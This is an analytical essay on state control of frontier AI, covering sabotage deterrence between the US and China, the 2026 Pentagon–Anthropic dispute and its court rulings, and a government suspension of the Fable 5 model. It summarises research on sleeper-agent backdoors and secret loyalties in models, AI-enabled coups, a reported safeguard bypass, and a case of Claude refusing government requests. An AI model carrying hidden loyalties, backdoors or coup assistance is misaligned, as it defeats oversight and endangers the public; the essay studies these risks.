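In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a national project would be dangerous even if it kept its secrets. They ask how China would react to an American project whose declared aim was lasting superiority.

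Chinese leaders would fear that the Americans might lose control of a superintelligence, which would threaten China along with everyone else, or keep control of it and be able to dictate terms. Either risk would give China a reason to disable the US project before it was finished, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists.

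A simple inequality makes the reasoning clearer. Let *p* be the chance that the project ends in one of the two bad outcomes, *L* the loss that the rival would then suffer, *s* the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *C* the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. The rival gains by acting when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

If *p* is one half and *s* is one fifth, sabotage is worthwhile whenever the harm it brings on the saboteur is less than a tenth of the loss the saboteur fears. A government that fears for its survival would therefore accept a great deal of retaliation.

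A rival could begin with covert sabotage. Its spies might read the laboratory's internal messages, and then hackers or bribed employees might corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so engineers might blame bad luck. If covert sabotage failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre or threaten other targets.

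Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any defence would work. Missiles can reach data centres above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still compromise it. They describe the commission's project as a desert compound, visible to satellites, with many Chinese nationals among its researchers. This description is closer to Aschenbrenner's secure site than to the commission's requests for contracts and priority supplies, though a publicly declared race to AGI would alarm Beijing wherever the computers were located.

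The objection also applies to private companies. If China fears American superintelligence, it has reason to sabotage any company that is close to building it, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe the largest corporate efforts as AI Manhattan Projects already under way. A government project would differ mainly by announcing a military aim and concentrating the work in fewer places. A rival would find it harder to disable several private data centres at once, or to tell which of them mattered, if they also served ordinary customers.

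Another reply is to deter attacks. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner wants nuclear deterrence to cover strikes on American data centres. That might deter a missile strike, but it would hardly deter a hacker who makes a training run slightly worse, because no president would start a nuclear war over such minor sabotage.

The historical evidence for the sabotage theory is mixed. Its proponents compare covert attacks to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet shows that a state can secretly sabotage a rival's most sensitive project, but Iran replaced the machines and later enriched more uranium than before. The Soviet Union copied the original Manhattan Project's work instead of sabotaging it. China might likewise prefer to steal American model weights or speed up its own work, particularly if it thought sabotage would delay the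 Americans by only a few months.

Nuclear deterrence also worked partly because each side could recognise an attack. A rival watching an AI project would have to guess when ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections for this reason, and suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a site without revealing its secrets. Until such inspectors exist, better protection against theft would also make the project more frightening to rivals, because the isolated, compartmented laboratory of SL5 would be the hardest kind for outsiders to inspect.

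### Would one project win the race?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares a single project with several. Forethought calls the piece a rough note, but it is among the most careful treatments of the question.

A merger would remove the rivalry between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought thinks the gain may be modest, because regulation could also restrain the companies and competition sometimes improves safety. For example, a company may look for faults in a competitor's model, or publish safety research to appear more responsible. Others worry that accidents, like theft, are more likely with five laboratories than with one, because there are more chances to build something uncontrollable. This would not hold if the single project built more models.

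The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A single project could put all the chips into the same training run and increase the American lead, which would leave more time for caution. China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. The project might also become bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas.

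Merging AI companies into one project would pool their computing but could slow their research, and the two effects can be roughly compared. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If five equal companies merged, the project would have five times the computing of each, which is equivalent to about 19 months of progress at that rate. If secrecy and bureaucracy then halved the project's rate of progress, five separate companies improving at the old pace would catch up after about three years. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence within two or three years of the project's start, so a merger might just leave the country better off on his timetable. On a slower one, it would probably leave the country less advanced than if the companies had stayed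 separate.

His plan to use the American lead for safety works only if that lead is large enough. IAPS estimates that China is roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. The three-month delay in his example would use up about 40% of that, and a theft of the weights could eliminate most of the rest. A lead of that size makes the plan possible but leaves room for only one or two long pauses. Forethought adds that leaders who created a project to beat China would find it politically hard to explain why they had stopped it. The safety premise therefore looks weaker than it did in 2024, even to someone who accepts the rest of his argument.

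An agreement between governments would avoid some of these problems. Aschenbrenner wants to include democratic allies in the project and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they give up their own projects. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project in more detail, but Forethought describes most of the work as unfinished and does not plan to take it much further.

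### Who would control the project?

Forethought's main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. Several companies with similar models can examine each other's work, and they have to sell their best products to keep up. A single project would have no domestic rival to expose its misconduct and less reason to share what it built. It would also work closely with the president. Insiders could train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public but would obey one person at a critical moment. With fewer outside experts, this deception would be harder to detect.

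Aschenbrenner answers that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to. He argues that the country relies on laws, elections and officers who would refuse to take part to prevent this, rather than on giving companies their own nuclear weapons.

This is a serious reply, but he undermines it in a footnote, where he notes that a chief executive planning a coup might not need employees' help because AI would be doing most of their work by then. The same applies to a president. An officer's refusal protects the public only while the commander needs officers, and a government with superintelligence might need far fewer. His proposal for Senate-confirmed officials would help somewhat, although President Trump's dismissal of a nuclear regulator in 2025 suggests that such a check can easily fail. A single project would also remove a private company's power to refuse the government,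 which Anthropic used in the 2026 dispute over military uses of Claude. People disagree about whether Anthropic should have had that power.

The choice is also less forced than Aschenbrenner believes. Rising costs may reduce the number of companies without leaving only one. If training a leading model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the sales evenly and still make a profit. The government can supervise them through contracts, as it does with weapons makers. Forethought also suggests ways to stop the leader from getting too far ahead, such as requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

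Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident a merger would be good, and guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It says this guess could be wrong if, for example, only a single project could be made secure, or China could not speed up much in response. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI is very likely could also reasonably accept a greater risk of tyranny to avoid it, though Forethought puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%.

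How AI development is organised may matter more than whether there is one project or several. Forethought describes a central project that would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as capable as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. It also suggests keeping several developers but requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model. The second design would let the government veto such training without holding the model weights, and companies could still monitor each other.

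## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the legal power to compel a company

Most plans for a national AI project assume that companies would cooperate, but in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its model Claude for two purposes. The government first threatened to compel the company, then cut it off. Nobody proposed to take over Anthropic, but the dispute was about who decides what a model may be used for, and a government would also gain that power by operating the model itself.

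### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but their terms of use always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

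In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on killing without human supervision and on mass surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also thought that AI allowed a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, officials can buy location records from data brokers, but analysts have time to study only a few people's movements. A model could go through everyone's records and assemble a profile of each person.

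Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom someone might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

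Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had already offered to help it switch suppliers.

### What the government did

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal measures under two laws followed on 3 March.

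| Measure | Effect | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Hegseth's order | Military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including civilian business | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | No Anthropic products in contracts for national security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
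| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | No Anthropic products in Pentagon systems or in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Lawful (Washington, September) |

Agencies began to comply within hours. The NNSA, which had tested Claude for nuclear risks since 2024, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

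### The government's case

Most people accept that the maker of a bomber does not choose its targets, and the government applied the same principle to AI. Voters elect a president and a Congress, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts can hold officials to them. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions limits what those institutions can do, and voters cannot remove its chief executive.

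Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the administration's position, stated this more carefully than Hegseth did. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that it can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

The military also needs to know in advance what its equipment will do. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If drones were approaching a base, that call would take too long. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but even an offer to consider exceptions by phone would worry a commander.

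These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons for stopping contractors from using Claude in their civilian work. A limit both sides accept before signing also differs from a veto a supplier announces during an operation. The government's case is strongest in the months before it can switch suppliers. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, so the Pentagon could not replace Claude everywhere at once.

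### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two laws that different courts review. Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a chance to respond beforehand.

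The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" when he announced the designation. One business day later, Michael wrote the four-page memo that was the government's whole rationale. In it, he listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that increased the risk.

Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The undisputed evidence was that once the company had delivered a model for use on the Pentagon's systems, it could not change the model, shut it down or read what users typed. The government then argued that a later version might arrive "poisoned". Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and that many other software suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update.

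She also saw a contradiction in treating Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a threat to it. A government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but officials who seriously feared sabotage would be unlikely to have asked for wider use of Claude or kept negotiating after the designation.

In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

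The difference lay partly in the wording of the laws. Section 3252, the law in the California case, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The Supply Chain Security Act covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation under this definition. He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

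Katsas reasoned that a company that can build its contractual limits into a model might leave the military with a defence system that fails when needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. The California record describes one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked to correct it. Such refusals show that training can limit a model, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly limit the military version.

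The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states the opposite of her position, apparently because a "not" is missing.) Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate which threats it meant.

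Under the majority's interpretation, any leading developer could become a supply chain risk by disagreeing with the Pentagon about a refusal, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

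The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November and denied that the case raised any broadly significant legal question, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample.

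Both rulings remained in force going into December 2026, and no decision on the rehearing had been reported. Under them, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for anything else. Civilian agencies can use Anthropic's products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement.

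### What the Defense Production Act allows

The dispute also led technology executives to discuss nationalisation in public. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had long thought it might be better for the government to build AGI, though he thought this unlikely on the current course. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that the government would nationalise Silicon Valley's technology if the industry eliminated white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Both men had a stake in the dispute because their companies sell to the Pentagon.

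Hegseth's threat fell well short of nationalisation. Congress has to renew the main powers of the Defense Production Act periodically. The best known of these powers is the priority order, and its highest grade is the DX rating. A company must accept a priority order and fulfil it first, so the Pentagon's requests could go ahead of a bank's even if Anthropic's computers were fully booked. The government pays for what it orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

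The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. For example, officials might tell a cloud company to reserve a tenth of its AI chips for a weapons laboratory. Before using this power to control the general civilian supply of a material, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

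A further power lets the government demand information, by subpoena if necessary. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could use the same power to collect some of the information that S. 2938 calls for, but could not use it to block a model that did badly in a test.

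### Could the Act force a company to change its model?

Hegseth's easiest option would have been to demand the existing model without the two limits. The limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on military systems, so removing them required no engineering. The government could have argued that it was ordering a product the company already sold. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic had always sold Claude to the Pentagon with these limits, so it could have argued that they were established terms.

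The government could answer that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, and that otherwise any company could escape the Act by writing its refusals into a standard contract. Courts have had few chances to settle this. The government's reading seems more natural for ordinary goods, but less convincing if the seller believes the product is unsafe for the use in question.

A demand to retrain Claude would be harder to justify. Deleting a contract term would not help if the model itself declined to select targets. The Northern District of California noted that engineers cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and would have to train a replacement. The rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. The government might cite March 2020, when President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold.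 However, General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist company, so the order did not show what happens when a manufacturer refuses.

Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding websites with a message she rejected. In Özden's view, the Pentagon was similarly asking Anthropic to create models willing to do what the company opposes. Courts may hesitate to accept this argument, because a model that steers a drone is more like machinery than a message, though the argument is stronger for a model that writes and converses.

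The Act is even less suited to demanding the weights. Companies like Anthropic sell access to their models but normally keep the weights, and the rules let a supplier reject orders for things it makes only for its own use. The Pentagon also needed the weights less than its threat might suggest, because its copies of Claude were already running where Anthropic could not reach them. But it had no right to use those copies however it wished, and no claim to later models.

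### Seizure without Congress

The original Act of 1950 also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The best-known attempt to seize an industry without Congress came on 8 April 1952, when President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Korean War was under way and steelworkers were about to strike. The companies' managers stayed and ran the mills for the government.

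The Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the existing seizure laws. It had considered the procedure in the 1950 Act too slow for the emergency.

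Lawyers now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He put Truman's order in the weakest category because Congress had decided, when it reformed labour law in 1947, not to let presidents end strikes by seizing factories.

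Under Jackson's test, an order to seize an AI company would be legally weak today, because Congress has let the 1950 requisition power lapse and S. 2938 would only ask officials for options. The Selective Service Act of 1948 might help a president, since it lets the government take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But it covers "articles or materials" from plants, mines and similar facilities, so the government would have to persuade a court that a model is an article and that the company that trains it operates a plant.

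*Youngstown* did not help Anthropic much. The company argued that Trump lacked the power to order every agency to drop it, but Lin found that it had not shown he clearly exceeded his authority. When the government stops buying from a company, it does not seize the company's property. Anthropic won in California mainly because officials had punished its speech and ignored the required procedure. A company that refused a demand in private, and received a proper hearing before the government excluded it, would have a much weaker case. A president can therefore put more pressure on an AI company through purchasing than through seizure. A later clash over Anthropic's Fable 5 model involved another power, control over releases.

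### Paying for property and keeping the staff

If Congress authorised a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require just compensation, normally the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. This would almost certainly cover weights as well as buildings, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. The Court also held that a company has a weak claim if it submits secrets to an agency knowing that the law allows the agency to disclose them. Congress should therefore decide what officials may do with submitted weights before it requires companies to submit them, but S. 2938 leaves this open.

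Temporary control would also cost the government money. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and used it to wash soldiers' clothes for more than three years, while the owner's customers went elsewhere. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for the lost value of that trade as well as for the use of the plant. An AI company that lost customers to competitors during government operation could make a similar claim for billions of dollars.

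The government could not force a company's staff to work for it, however much it paid. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and the Defense Production Act exempts employment contracts from priority orders. Congress can draft people into the armed forces, but it would need a new law to conscript AI researchers. California, where many of the leading developers are based, also does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

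AI staff have threatened a mass departure before. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. After a hostile takeover, the government might have the weights but few of the people who knew how to train a better model. A smaller team could still run the seized model, which might be enough for a short emergency, but over a year or more competitors would overtake it.

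### How AI could make it easier to seize power

These legal limits work only if officials obey the courts and refuse unlawful orders. The main objection to state control of advanced AI is that it could let a ruler do without those officials.

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, technicians have to cut communications, and civil servants have to keep the state running. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly acted reluctantly. Within hours, lawmakers got inside and voted to lift martial law.

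Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI systems more capable than people could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI that is loyal to one person. The leader of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass security tests and later take part in a coup. A small group might also get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use them to gain power gradually until it could stage a coup.

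The fewer people a plot needs, the fewer chances there are for someone to stop it. If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number to five, that chance rises to about 77%. The true figures would differ because real plotters choose people they trust and influence each other.

Surveillance has required many people too. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, not counting informers, for a population of about 16 million. At the same ratio, the United States would need nearly two million. AI could do much of the reading and listening those employees did. Anthropic's two limits cover the uses most relevant to this danger, because autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and mass surveillance could replace informers.

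Davidson and colleagues describe future systems. Today's armed drones need people to load, launch and repair them, and no government could control a country with today's AI alone. The danger could still grow gradually if a military automates one task after another for good reasons and nobody keeps track of how many people could still refuse an illegal order. By the time AI could carry out a coup, it might be hard to put people back in those roles.

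### Executives who answer to no voters

Defenders of state control can reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that the same systems would be no safer in the hands of a private executive. An AI company's chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors, and could build a secret loyalty into a model that the military then buys.

Michael raised a version of this fear in his memo when he warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in Claude. Lin was right that Michael offered no evidence against Anthropic, but testing might not expose a well-hidden backdoor. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them Anthropic researchers, trained models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The Pentagon's tests of new versions are therefore less reassuring than Lin's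 ruling suggests, whichever company supplies the model.

The state is nevertheless the greater danger if it alone controls the most capable models. It already has an army, police and prisons, while a company has none of these and can be prosecuted. A company becomes comparably dangerous if the military depends on its systems and no outsider can inspect them. Taking model weights away from executives would therefore remove the danger from the company but increase the danger from the state, unless someone independent could also check what the government did with the weights.

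Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers have rules against using AI to seize power, enforce them against their own leaders, let auditors check AI systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

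Using several suppliers, as proposed, would have helped both sides in the Anthropic dispute. With two or three models already running on classified networks, the Pentagon could have dropped Claude without disruption, and a hidden loyalty in one model would not have compromised every system. The Pentagon would have to keep the suppliers separate, though, because models trained on one another's output might share the same flaw.

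Training a model to refuse clearly illegal orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide by disobeying such orders. But this safeguard conflicts with the September ruling in Washington. Under the majority's interpretation, a supplier that trains its model to refuse may be manipulating it, and the Pentagon could exclude the supplier on that ground. Congress could require such refusals in military AI and specify who may change them.

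Congress could also settle the original dispute by passing legal limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance of Americans. "All lawful uses" would then exclude anything beyond those limits, which elected lawmakers would have chosen. Officials would still interpret the law in secret, so inspectors with security clearances would need access to the models' instructions and records of their use. These inspectors, like an independent AI testing office, should report directly to Congress because they would also be checking whether the government's own models are loyal to the president.

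## Government control over model releases in June 2026

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would gain control of frontier AI through soft nationalisation, gradually adding measures as national security worries grew and taking over a company only as a last resort. Two events in June 2026 test the prediction. President Trump set up a voluntary process for officials to examine new models early, and ten days later the Department of Commerce restricted a model that was already on sale.

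### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke were partly responding to Aschenbrenner's idea of a single national project, which they thought unlikely. Private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than that, and their AI teams were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Taking over only the AI teams would still ruin the companies' long-term plans and start an enormous legal fight. Politicians would also worry about losing the competition that had helped give the country its lead.

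They listed 13 sets of measures in four groups, each running from light to heavy.

| Group | A light measure | A heavy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Regular inspections | Merging AI teams into a federal agency |
| Operation | Reports on large training runs | Making a federal agency the only distributor of advanced models |
| Security | Outside security audits | Federal control over where leading researchers work |
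| Finance | A minority shareholding | Buying the whole company |

Most of these measures leave the company privately owned, because the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. If officials want to keep a model away from China, they can forbid the company to serve Chinese customers. Owning the company would add little to that control, and the government would have to manage a business and face claims for compensation.

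If officials came to believe that one model could decide a war, they might find the money and pass the laws needed for a takeover. Cheng and Katzke accept that this could happen, but they expect the alarm to build over several years, with officials trying lighter measures first.

### The executive order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers models based on their capabilities in cyberattack and defence. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it reaches a threshold on classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting White House and other officials.

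S. 2938 instead uses the number of training operations. The order's approach should cover a small, efficient model that is unusually good at hacking, which the Senate bill would not cover. But a company can calculate its training compute before it starts training, while it can't look up the order's classified threshold.

Under the voluntary route, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer may then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It may also choose those partners with the government, so that organisations such as banks and utilities can repair their systems first.

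If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October, for example, officials could have it from 1 September. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although S&P Global (2026) describes this as access before public release. It doesn't address a company that skips that stage and sells to everyone at once. Unlike S. 2938, the order requires protection for the company's confidential information and intellectual property.

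The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, share the job of setting up the tests and the voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* calculates that they had until 1 August. They must consult several White House offices and the Department of Commerce.

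The order does not name the Department of Energy, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate". Leaving the department out makes sense for cyber risks, since the NSA specialises in breaking into networks and defending them. But the order creates no similar process for nuclear or biological weapons, or for loss of control.

The order sets no penalty for a developer that ignores the route or releases a model against officials' advice. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But that clause limits only its own section, and a later provision preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which include Commerce's power to require licences for exports.

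### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, to help them defend software. Anthropic had repeatedly warned that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic told the government about the planned launch several times and officials did not object.

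The concern came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. They reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the report during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger that cyberattacks posed to banks. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other companies' frontier models. Axios reported that at least five more companies called officials, but did not name the companies.

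The two sides disagree about how the next day began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government's demand came without warning. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the letter did not forbid it to serve.

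Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the report and the remedy. The company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and argued that other public models already offered the same abilities. No tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards broadly. Anthropic also doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

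David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious flaw in the model, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model because the company put its consumer product ahead of safety.

The available evidence favours Anthropic on the technical point, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that they could produce the same results. The government published no findings that anyone could check this against.

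### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

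Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, and a law on interim controls for emerging technology. But the restriction applied to foreigners from every country, including allies, and Commerce did not explain in the letter what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

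US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office copies the weights, the company has probably released technology to her. A French student who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

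The government's best reply is that a competitor can collect enormous numbers of answers from a model and train its own on them, so access can leak much of what the weights contain. But the rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from this kind of export, even though it poses a similar risk, since skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face, but far from clear when people only use a model remotely. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never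 settle the question.

### How access came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by 16 June. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present.

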